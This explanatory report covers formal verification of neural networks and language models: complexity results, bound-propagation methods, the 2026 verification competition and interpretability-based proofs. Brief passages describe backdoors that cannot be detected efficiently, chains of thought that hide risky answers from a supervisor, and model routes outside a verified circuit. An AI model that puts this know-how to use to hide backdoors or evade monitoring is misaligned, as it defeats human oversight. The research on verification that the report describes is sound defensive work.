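For models that process text, the difficulty of checking depends heavily on how long the text may be and how precise the arithmetic is. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied transformer encoders, which read a whole text and give one verdict. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied transformers with hard attention, in which each position takes information from exactly one other position, in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. Alsmann and Lange (2025) studied state space models in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*.

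| Architecture | Assumptions | Satisfiability problem |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward ReLU network | Numerical inputs, exact arithmetic | NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder | Text of any length, exact arithmetic | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | Text of any length, bits per value grow with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | Text of limited length | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how one counts the limit |
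| Transformer encoder | Text of any length, fixed-width arithmetic | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Hard-attention transformer | Text of any length | EXPSPACE-complete |
| State space model | Text of any length, exact arithmetic or logarithmic precision | Undecidable |
| State space model | Text of limited length, with the limit counted in full | NP-complete |
| State space model, update depends on the token | Text of any length, constant number of bits per value | PSPACE-complete |
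| Other recurrent networks | Text of any length, constant number of bits per value | PSPACE-complete |
| Graph network | One fixed graph, fixed number of rounds, ReLU units | NP-complete |

The entry for transformers with limited text depends on how the limit counts toward the size of the problem, although the work involved is the same either way. If a limit of one million tokens adds a million to the problem's size, an offending text is never much longer than the problem, and satisfiability is NP-complete. If the limit adds only the seven digits needed to write it down, the text can be exponentially longer than the problem, and satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete.

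*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) shows that satisfiability, the problem of whether a transformer accepts any text, is undecidable even for transformers with two attention layers and no information about word order. Such a transformer can spread its attention evenly over a text to measure each token's share of it, and use these shares to test polynomial equations. For instance, it can accept exactly those texts in which x³ + y³ = z³, where x, y and z are the numbers of a's, b's and c's and none of them is zero. Whether it accepts any text depends on whether two positive cubes can add up to a third. By Fermat's last theorem they can't, so this transformer accepts nothing. But no algorithm can determine for every polynomial equation whether it has whole-number solutions, so none can solve satisfiability for every transformer of this kind.

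The proof requires numbers precise enough to represent ever larger counts. In fixed-width arithmetic, a share and a slightly smaller one eventually round to the same value. This rounding makes the problem decidable, although it made soundness harder to achieve.

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove the EXPSPACE lower bound by building transformers that count. One accepts a text only if it lists the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, with other symbols between them. At the end of each number, the model attends to the end of the previous one and checks that the number has increased by one. A more elaborate version stacks such lists in rows. Its size grows only polynomially with a parameter n, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. If the accepted texts were the dangerous ones, a search that started with short texts would never find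 one in practice. The construction relies on attention to the most recent match. If attention always goes to the earliest match instead, the problem drops to NEXPTIME.

A state space model updates its internal state h with each token x by the rule

hₜ = gate(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + inc(xₜ)

For each token, the model multiplies its old state by a gate, which may depend on the token, and adds the token's own contribution. Adding 1 or −1 turns an entry of the state into a counter, and a machine with two unlimited counters can run any computer program. Alsmann and Lange build a model that takes a list of steps as input and accepts it only if it is a complete and correct run of a given machine. Such a list exists only if the machine finishes, so satisfiability is undecidable.

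With fixed-width arithmetic the counters are finite, so a state made up of D numbers with k bits each has at most 2^(kD) possible values. A verifier can explore these one token at a time while storing little more than the current state, so polynomial memory is enough, though the search may still take exponential time. Alsmann and Lange prove that satisfiability is also PSPACE-hard for models whose gate depends on the token. They do this by turning temporal logic formulas into models that accept exactly the traces satisfying the formulas. They prove only that the problem is NP-hard and in PSPACE for models that use the same gate for every token.

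The same reasoning gives the table's result for other recurrent networks. The search works on any network with finitely many states, and the hardness result also applies because state space models are a special kind of recurrent network.

In a graph network, each node repeatedly combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. If the graph and the number of rounds of combining are fixed, and the nodes use only sums and ReLUs, one can write the whole calculation as a single feedforward network. This is why the table lists checking a graph network as NP-complete. The argument doesn't cover specifications that have to hold for graphs of every size.

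### Chain of thought and looping

A transformer that answers immediately can do only a limited kind of computation. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer with logarithmic precision can be simulated by circuits whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input. Under standard assumptions, such a transformer therefore can't correctly solve every system of linear equations once the systems are large enough. Chain of thought removes this limit because the model can build on results it has already written down.

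*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) describes a construction in which the model adds each new token to the end of the text, and attention retrieves tokens from fixed distances back. The recent text therefore works like a set of queues, with new symbols joining at the back and old ones leaving at the front. The rest of the network applies a fixed rule that determines the next state and the symbols to add from the current state and the symbols at the front. A machine with enough queues can run any program.

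A system is Turing-complete if, with enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that a computer program can. Zhou and Lu trace the first proof that text-generating transformers are Turing-complete to Pérez and colleagues in 2021. Early constructions needed more bits per number for longer inputs, but newer ones use a constant number of bits. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to softmax attention, the kind that real language models use.

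If the chain of thought has no length limit, questions about these models are as hard as questions about programs in general. A prompt can describe a program and ask the model to write "approved" when the program finishes. Deciding whether the model ever writes "approved" is then the halting problem, and Rice's theorem applies in full.

A cap on the number of tokens makes the problem finite. For one prompt and a model that doesn't choose tokens at random, a verifier can just run the model. Checking all prompts remains hard. Feng and Stiller describe a single transformer with fixed weights that uses its chain of thought to check a proposed solution to a logic puzzle and leaks a secret if the solution is correct. The first part of the prompt states the puzzle, and the user supplies the solution. Proving that no user can extract the secret is co-NP-complete. So a model that can reason about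 arbitrary puzzles can be hard to check even if its weights aren't unusual, because some of its prompts will contain hard puzzles.

Randomness makes it harder to check specifications that limit the probability of a bad response. If the model makes only one random choice, at the end, and lists the probability of each answer, the verifier can add up the probabilities of the bad ones. In a chain of thought, every randomly chosen token can affect everything after it, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. Feng and Stiller show that this makes it much harder to prove that no prompt causes a leak with a probability above one half. The problem goes from co-NP to co-NP^PP, which adds the power to count exponentially many outcomes. For a single prompt, repeated runs can still indicate whether the probability is within the limit, unless it is very close to the limit.

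A looped transformer runs through the same layers L times for each token. In Zhou and Lu's construction, it carries out L steps of a program per token, within certain limits on L. If a computation takes a million tokens without looping, 100 loops reduce this to about 10,000, and 99 of every 100 steps don't appear in the text.

*To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) shows that looping can save even more when parts of a computation can run in parallel. To add 1,024 numbers, a chain of thought needs a number of steps proportional to the 1,023 additions. A looped model can add many pairs at once, halving how many numbers remain each time, so it needs a number of loops proportional to the ten rounds of halving. A verifier can treat a fixed number of loops as extra layers of an ordinary transformer, but it then has to check a much deeper network.

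### What the worst case predicts about trained models

None of the undecidability results applies directly to a deployed model, because each requires unlimited text or unlimited precision. Real context windows have a maximum length (Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of 256,000 tokens), and real hardware uses a fixed number of bits per value. The results still imply that no method can be sound, complete and independent of these limits all at once.

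NP-completeness applies to checking models with limited inputs, but it describes the hardest models in a family. Programs that solve logic puzzles handle many industrial problems with huge numbers of variables, even though they take exponential time in the worst case. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances in computing are already delivering most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP. A trained network may likewise be much easier to check than one designed to encode a puzzle.

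Bergsträßer and colleagues say that experiments disagree about whether training produces the compact transformers that their proof relies on. They suggest looking for classes of transformer that can't encode huge counters, because these might be easier to verify. However, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained transformers to compare powers of token counts, such as whether the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's. Training can therefore produce at least some of the ingredients of their undecidability proof.

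The worst case matters more if someone wants a model to be hard to check. Feng and Stiller cite work showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can hide a backdoor in a classifier so well that no efficient test can detect it. Other researchers have designed transformer backdoors that are infeasible to trigger without knowing the secret input. A company can reasonably hope for an easy case if it trains the model itself, but not if it receives the model from an untrusted supplier.

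Complexity classes can also make a problem look easier than it is. An algorithm that takes n³ steps is polynomial, but for a network with a billion weights that means 10²⁷ steps. On the other hand, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange note that the existing methods for transformers are all incomplete, so their own results don't directly limit these methods. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few works on verifying transformers.

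### Are the proposed successors easier to check?

State space models seem to be the easiest to check. With fixed-width arithmetic and text of any length, their satisfiability problem is in PSPACE, while it is EXPSPACE-complete for hard-attention transformers. State space models also remain finite-state machines when they write a chain of thought, because they can't reread it. A verifier can therefore in principle determine whether such a model ever stops, even if its output has no length limit.

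This advantage is smaller than it looks. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that some behaviours of a small transformer require an exponentially larger recurrent network or state space model, and checking the larger model can cancel the benefit of the easier class. These models also have an astronomical number of states, since even a small model's hidden state of about 41,000 bits allows 2⁴¹⁰⁰⁰ values. When the context is limited, which is the case that matters most in practice, satisfiability is NP-complete for both architectures.

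Looped transformers are no easier than ordinary ones, since a looped transformer with one loop is an ordinary transformer.

Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits on what it can compute in one pass. Companies need this parallelism to train very large models, so a successor to the transformer may well share those limits. The limits wouldn't make it easy to verify, because checking is already NP-hard for a network with a single hidden layer, which is about as limited as a useful network can be.

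Feng and Stiller found a kind of transformer that a verifier can check completely in polynomial time. Its early layers can combine only nearby tokens, and a single attention head then takes a weighted average over the whole text, as in the password example. The window of nearby tokens must also grow no faster than the logarithm of the text's length, and the model must choose between two outputs by a simple linear rule. Certification becomes co-NP-complete with two layers of attention over the whole text, even if each layer has only one head. Large language models have dozens of layers with many heads in each, so a developer who wanted this guarantee would have to give up much of what makes them useful.

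## How large a neural network can be checked today?

There is no single size limit. At the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers, the winning tool proved all 18 properties tested on an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). On two transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each, it proved only 123 of 200 properties. Following a verifier through a small example shows why parameter count is a poor guide to what can be checked.

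### From intervals to straight lines

The simplest kind of bound propagation keeps an interval for every value in the network. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the lower end of each input's interval where the weight is positive and the upper end where the weight is negative. For the highest value it does the reverse. For a layer that computes y = Wx + b, this gives

lower(y) = W⁺ · lower(x) + W⁻ · upper(x) + b
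upper(y) = W⁺ · upper(x) + W⁻ · lower(x) + b

where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones.

When the small function from the start is written as y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z = y₁ + y₂, these formulas put y₁ and y₂ between −2 and 2, and z between −4 and 4. The range for z is twice as wide as it should be.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin use this example to explain a better method called CROWN, which keeps formulas instead of intervals. It works backwards from the output and replaces each value with its formula in terms of the layer before:

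z = y₁ + y₂ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁

Only at the end does it insert the range of the inputs, so it gets the exact answer, −2 to 2.

Real networks also contain nonlinear units. Suppose that y₁ and y₂ each pass through a ReLU unit, so that z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂). The graph of a ReLU bends at 0, and no single linear formula matches it. CROWN therefore encloses the graph between two straight lines. If the input y lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it, then

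λy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l) / (u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. A later version, α-CROWN, tunes this slope separately for each unit to make the final bounds as tight as it can.

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so ReLU(y) is at most y/2 + 1. Adding the two units gives z ≤ (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, so z is at most 3. Interval bounds alone give 4, and the true maximum is 2.

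If the specification requires z ≤ 2.5, an upper bound of 3 doesn't show whether the network meets it. The verifier then splits the problem into pieces and computes a bound for each, a method called branch and bound. It can split the set of inputs or split by whether a ReLU unit is on or off.

- If y₁ is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 2, so z ≤ 2.
- If y₁ is at least 0 and y₂ is negative, then z = y₁, which is at most 2.
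- If both are at least 0, then z = y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2.

The number of cases in a proof can double with every unit that needs splitting, which is how the NP-completeness of the problem shows up in practice. The verification method β-CROWN builds the case distinctions into the bound calculation, so a graphics processor (GPU) can work through thousands of cases at once. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness.

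### Why attention is harder to bound

An attention head gives each position in the text a score s and then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

The attention weights always add up to 1, so when one rises, others must fall. Interval arithmetic ignores this because it bounds each weight separately. Suppose there are two positions whose scores differ by at most 1. Each weight then lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. If both positions hold the value 10, the head's output is 10 whatever the weights are. But interval arithmetic allows both weights to be low or both to be high, so it gives a range of 5.4 to 14.6. The next layer's bounds must cover these impossible values, and calculating them the same way adds more.

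*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes all the weights with formulas in the same variables, so the connection between them survives when the verifier subtracts one weight from another. In tests with 200,000 samples per configuration, no value fell outside the bounds. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) tightens the bounds for transformers by optimising the softmax exactly.

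Better bounds on the softmax solve only part of the problem. The scores are products of two quantities that both depend on the input, and linear bounds approximate such products poorly. Splitting also helps less than it does with a ReLU, which consists of two straight pieces and can be bounded exactly after one split. The softmax is curved everywhere, so each split only reduces the error.

### The 2026 competition

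*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that 11 teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 contest. Eight teams entered the year before, and one withdrew (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The tools ran on rented machines of equal cost with at most one GPU each. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150.

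α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above, won, as it has every year since 2021. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers created with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108, and PyRAT came third with 2,679.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
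| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
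| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95.2% |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 100% |

The overall figure of 94% is inflated because almost a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers. Without them, it falls to 91%. The entrants also vote on which sets count towards the main track.

The vision transformers matter most for AGI because their design is the closest to that of today's language models. They sort small colour pictures into ten categories. Each picture is 3,072 numbers, and the specification requires the category to stay the same when every number changes by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The designers made the networks unusually small, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer, and replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify.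 The resulting networks classify only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly.

The 61.5% result understates what the tool can do in one respect, because the designers removed every picture that a basic version of CROWN could already verify. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, which would be a remarkable advance if correct. That score needs independent confirmation, because the designers also removed the pictures for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also received penalties on ten problems in other sets.

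Wrong answers came from finished tools as well as unfinished ones. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. For a safety case, the number of false proofs matters more than the number of problems solved.

### What matters besides size

Most of the largest networks in the table have very few inputs that can vary. This makes them much easier to check, because the verifier can split the inputs instead of the ReLU units. If there are two inputs, cutting each range into 100 parts gives 10,000 squares to check. With 3,072 inputs, cutting each range in half gives more than 10⁹²⁴ pieces. VGGNet16 is an exception, as some of its problems let every pixel change. But there were only 18 of them, and the time limits averaged 20 minutes per problem, compared with 100 seconds for the vision transformers.

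Depth matters because errors in the bounds compound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this by accident, when a method of saving memory required plain intervals in parts of a network. The bounds moved by about 2.5 for a network with two such parts, and by about 750, enough to make them useless, for a network of the same width with three.

The type of operation matters too. α,β-CROWN solved a larger share of the problems for the CIFAR-100 classifiers, which use ReLU units and no attention, than for the vision transformers. The classifiers have the same number of inputs as the transformers, but at least 30 times as many parameters and far more layers. This comparison is rough because the two sets differ in more than architecture, but it fits the argument about softmax.

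Recurrent models show a similar pattern. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measured how large a change to one token a verifier can prove harmless as the distance between that token and the rest of the document grows. When the verifier used intervals, the provable change collapsed with distance for two older designs, the GRU and the LSTM, but not for two state space models, one of them Mamba. The state space models multiply each entry of their state by a nonnegative number and don't mix the entries with each other, so interval arithmetic loses much less information. The experiment used small text classifiers, but it is some evidence that a change of architecture can make the same method work much better while still taking little compute.

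Two networks can compute the same function, yet one can be harder to check than the other. One set of competition problems uses existing networks rewritten so that their outputs stay the same but more ReLU units could be either on or off. The winning tool still solved all 120 problems, but PyRAT solved 78% and another tool, n2v, solved 28%.

Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classifies 57% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that it withstands such changes for 35%. For a network trained against changes of 2/255, the figures are 84% and 66%. Across six networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

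### Memory

A verifier also has to fit in a computer's memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried the verifier CROWN on a network with a single hidden layer and about a billion weights. The layer's weights take up 4 GB, but computing the bounds took almost 27 GB, because CROWN also has to store the coefficients of its linear formulas.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin then tried two ways of dividing the work between two GPUs, both borrowed from training large models. One divides the weights and the coefficients, so that each GPU does half of every calculation. This almost exactly halved the memory per GPU. However, the GPUs would have to communicate constantly to get good bounds for the units inside a divided part, so they used plain intervals for those units, which gave the bad results for deep networks described above.

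The other way divides only the storage. Each GPU keeps half the weights, collects the missing weights for each layer just before using it, and discards them afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, and the bounds were identical to the last bit. For wide networks, this lowered peak memory by 34% to 39%.

Dividing the weights among GPUs saved no memory once branch and bound was running. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the weights took up about 1.5 MB, but the tuned slopes of the ReLU lines took up about 1.5 GB. The verifier needs a slope for every unit, in every case it is processing, for every output it has to bound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes instead. The one transformer they tested, from the competition's vision set, has 0.3 MB of weights and needed about 1 GB on each GPU. They never used more than two GPUs, so these experiments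 don't show how well the approach would work on the thousands of GPUs that AI companies own.

### Rounding

Most of these proofs also ignore the deployed network's rounding errors, which allowed Szász and colleagues to mislead every verifier they tried. They distinguish theoretically sound verifiers from practically sound ones. A theoretically sound verifier gives bounds that contain the network's exact output, despite the verifier's own rounding. It can do this by always rounding its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up. A practically sound verifier gives bounds that contain whatever the deployed network outputs, including its rounding errors. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes far more computation.

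The competition's organisers had the same problem judging counterexamples. In earlier years they had allowed a small tolerance on the specification, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026 they ran every proposed counterexample on a fixed version of standard software. If the output broke the specification exactly, the counterexample counted in full. If it came within 0.0001 of breaking it, the organisers gave points to the tool that found the counterexample but didn't penalise tools that had claimed a proof. They acknowledge that no such rule can settle borderline cases for every implementation.

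For one system on known hardware, a developer could allow for rounding error by proving a stricter limit. If an output must stay below 3 and rounding can never shift it by more than 0.01, it is enough to prove that the exact output stays below 2.99. Establishing the 0.01 is hard for a deep network, because a worst-case estimate of the rounding error also grows from layer to layer.

### Bounds on a language model's responses

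BEAVER, which Wadhwa and colleagues first presented in December 2025, puts bounds on the probability that a language model's response to a given prompt obeys a rule. It works with models of up to 70 billion parameters because it uses only their next-token probabilities and doesn't calculate bounds inside the network.

1. Start with an empty response. At this point the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.
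2. From the list of undecided texts, pick the one that the model is most likely to produce.
3. If the text is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and put each extended text on the list.
4. If the text is a finished response, check it against the rule and record it as good or bad.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when every undecided text is less likely than a chosen tolerance or the budget of runs is used up.

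The total probability of the good responses found so far is a lower bound on the probability of a good response, and 1 minus the total probability of the bad ones is an upper bound. Both bounds are always valid, so the user can stop at any time.

Suppose the rule is that a response must not reveal a private email address. The first run gives a probability of 0.7 that the response begins with token A and 0.2 that it begins with token B. A second run gives a probability of 0.9 that the model stops after A. The response A reveals no address, so the lower bound rises to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A third run gives a probability of 0.75 that the model stops after B. If the response B reveals an address, the upper bound falls to 1 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.85. Three runs have proved that the model's probability of obeying the rule is between 63% and 85%.

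Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that extends one text per run can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs. Their program drops very unlikely tokens to run faster, but it counts the probability of those tokens as undecided, so the bounds remain sound.

They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three rules, against leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and using toxic language. For each rule they used 300 prompts designed to provoke violations. They called a prompt risky if the upper bound fell below 0.9 and safe if the lower bound reached 0.9, so even a "safe" prompt may produce a bad response one time in ten.

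Llama-3.3-70B was risky on 279 toxic-language prompts and safe on one, with 20 undecided. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, was risky on 54 and safe on 142. A comparison program that drew random responses and added up their probabilities showed only 34 of the Llama prompts to be risky, despite using more than four times as many runs. Insecure code was harder to settle, with 40% to 54% of prompts left undecided, depending on the model. Checking a prompt took about two minutes on average.

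Wadhwa and colleagues also looked at models that write a chain of thought before answering. They sampled chains and bounded the probability of a bad answer after each one. In one model, 22% of the chains with secure draft code led to a risky answer, and in another 49% did. A supervisor who read only the chain would have missed these violations.

The main limit is the length of the responses, which could have at most 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other rules. Suppose that a model's most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step. Its most likely response then has a probability of about 3% at 32 tokens, but about 10⁻⁴⁶ at 1,000 tokens. With the tolerance of 0.001 that Wadhwa and colleagues used for code and toxic language, BEAVER would abandon every text of this model after at most 66 tokens. They acknowledge that the number of possible texts grows very rapidly with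 length.

BEAVER can also prove danger more easily than safety. At the paper's 90% threshold, it needs to find bad responses with a total probability of just over 10% to show that a prompt is risky, but good responses with a total of 90% to show that it is safe. With a threshold of 99.9%, it could leave at most 0.1% of the probability undecided when proving safety. The bounds apply only to the exact weights and to one standard way of drawing tokens from the model's probabilities.

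### The distance to a frontier model

A company might want to prove that its frontier model, one of the most capable available, will not help anyone make a biological weapon. Even Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a frontier model, has almost a million times as many parameters as the larger vision transformers in the competition. The main obstacle, more than scale, is that the company would have to prove a different kind of statement from those checked in the competition.

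A proof about a vision transformer covers one picture and every picture within 1/255 of it. That set contains more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ pictures, which all look the same to a person. Language has no equivalent set, because one changed word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one, and two requests for the same weapon may share no words. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes in meaning. Without one, the company can't write down the set of inputs that its proof should cover.

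BEAVER avoids this problem by taking prompts one at a time, but the company's claim is about every prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues partly address this by drawing prompts at random and generalising from them. They showed with 95% confidence that each of the five models is risky on at least 42% of the prompts in their collection about email addresses. Random sampling works well for showing that a model is unsafe, but it gives only weak evidence of safety because an attacker doesn't pick prompts at random. A dangerous answer may also run to thousands of tokens or emerge over a long conversation, and checking the rule requires a program that can recognise it.

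*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore, where more than 100 participants from 11 countries met to agree on priorities for safety research. It defines verification broadly, as "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification. Even so, it states that the current science of building trustworthy AI "does not fully cover all risks", which understates how far formal proof falls short.

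The results of 2026 haven't changed this much. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, from October, still describes solvers and methods like bound propagation as applicable only to small networks, but predicts that progress will make it feasible to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. The competition partly supports this prediction for image classifiers built from ReLU units. Before it could come true for transformers, verifiers would have to handle more than three layers.

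## Can a trained model be checked through a simpler description of it?

The verifiers in the 2026 competition compute bounds from a network's weights without using any knowledge of what the network has learned to do. That can waste a lot of work. If a network has learned to add two numbers, an engineer who knows this could reason about x + y instead of thousands of units.

To turn this idea into a proof, someone finds a short description g of what the network f computes, proves that g stays close to f, and then verifies g with enough margin to cover the difference. Finding g is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow. They usually support their descriptions with examples and experiments, but a safety proof needs a guarantee that the description is accurate enough. Getting that guarantee has turned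 out to be the hard part.

### Proofs that use an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, started with a very small transformer with one layer and one attention head. They trained 151 copies, from different random starting points, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the copies got 99.92% of all possible inputs right.

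All the copies work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies the number with the most weight. If the largest number is 50 and the next largest is 47, then 50 gets about 40 times as much weight as 47, and the model outputs 50.

Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove lower bounds on the model's accuracy. Each proof combines a program that calculates a number from the weights with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number can't exceed the model's true accuracy. They used the explanation to design the program, but the argument holds even if the explanation is wrong. A bad explanation therefore makes the bound weak but not false. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other methods.

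They devised 102 ways of proving such bounds, which differ enormously in length. These are averages over the 151 models:

| Proof | What it uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing, it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| "Cubic" | The separate paths through the model | 34 million | 95.3% |
| "Sub-cubic" | Also how attention depends on the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |
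| "Sub-cubic", without one refinement | The same | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the model is right on simple inputs such as (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30), one can show it is also right on mixtures of them such as (10, 20, 50, 30). This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

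The refinement in the last two rows uses a little understanding of the model to improve the bound. Suppose one part of a model contributes y, which lies between 0 and 10, and another contributes 10 − y, give or take 0.1. Their sum is never below 9.9. A proof that takes the minimum of each part separately gets −0.1, because it lets y be 0 in the first part and 10 in the second. If we know that the second part is nearly 10 − y, we can move that term into the first part, where the y's cancel, and take the worst case only for the remaining 0.1. In the real proofs, this doubled the bound with about the same amount of arithmetic.

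But a proof also has to account for everything the explanation leaves out. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they replaced each of the matrices behind the attention scores with its single strongest pattern. The leftover errors were small, but their worst possible combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than their actual effect in the model, so the resulting bound was useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem will get worse with depth, and their model had only one layer.

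### Circuits and attention heads in GPT-2

Two projects in 2026 applied related methods to models the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Both had to make the claim much narrower to work with models of that size.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) looked for circuits, which are small parts of a network that carry out one task. One task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and another was to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Somani kept finding circuits that were almost right. One bracket circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts, and the next was right on 255 of 256. The one after that was right on all 512 prompts in a further set, but it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it was hardly simpler than the model. For quotation marks, the first two circuits were right on all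 256 new prompts, but the third was wrong on one of 512.

Somani built a circuit that a solver could check, starting from a GPT-2-sized model with piecewise-linear components in place of the usual softmax and activation functions. Somani removed the steps that rescale the values in each layer, which barely affected how well the model predicts text, and replaced selected attention heads with short programs that use explicit rules to select positions in the text. Somani then trained only the weights attached to those programs. The three connections in the final circuit run from the input to the first feedforward block, from that block to one program, and from that program to the output.

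A verifier proved four properties of this circuit in 67 seconds, on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The circuit makes the correct choice, the choice doesn't depend on irrelevant content, each connection is necessary for some of the prompts, and the choice stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each of the circuit's final internal values. Running the prompts would have established the first property, but the last needs a proof because it covers infinitely many cases.

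Somani states that the proof covers only the constructed circuit and does not show how the original model did the task. In one experiment, with the two relevant attention heads removed and no program yet inserted, the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly, so it already had another route to the answer. That route remains in the modified model, and a supervisor who watched only the verified circuit could miss what the rest of the model was doing.

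A smaller experiment better shows what solvers can add to interpretability. Somani had a short program meant to explain how a network tracks quotation marks, and it agreed with the network on every example in the data. But the solver found that they disagreed on the sequence of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program gave the sensible answer, a double closing mark, while the network gave a single one, so the explanation had described what the network ought to do rather than what it did.

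Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested other researchers' published claims about a model without changing the model. One claim is that heads 0.1 and 0.10, both in the first layer of GPT-2 small, attend to earlier copies of a repeated word. For 60 sentences with a repeated name, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head's most-attended token stays the same however the numbers representing the input shift, up to 0.0005 each. They proved this for head 0.10 on all 60 sentences, but for head 0.1 on only one. This difference is a good reason to stop treating the two heads as equivalent, although a failed proof doesn't show that the most-attended token would actually change.

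The shifts are tiny, however. By the researchers' calibration, a shift two to four times as large spans only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so none of these certificates covers changing a single word. Beyond the first layer, the bounds are also not fully proven, because they include an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimate from samples and multiply by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 tests. On the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, they certified 41% of cases, at about 45 minutes per sample, whereas a search for violations found none in 91% of cases.

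### Automata and programs

A circuit is still part of a neural network. Other researchers want to describe the model in a form that verification tools already handle well.

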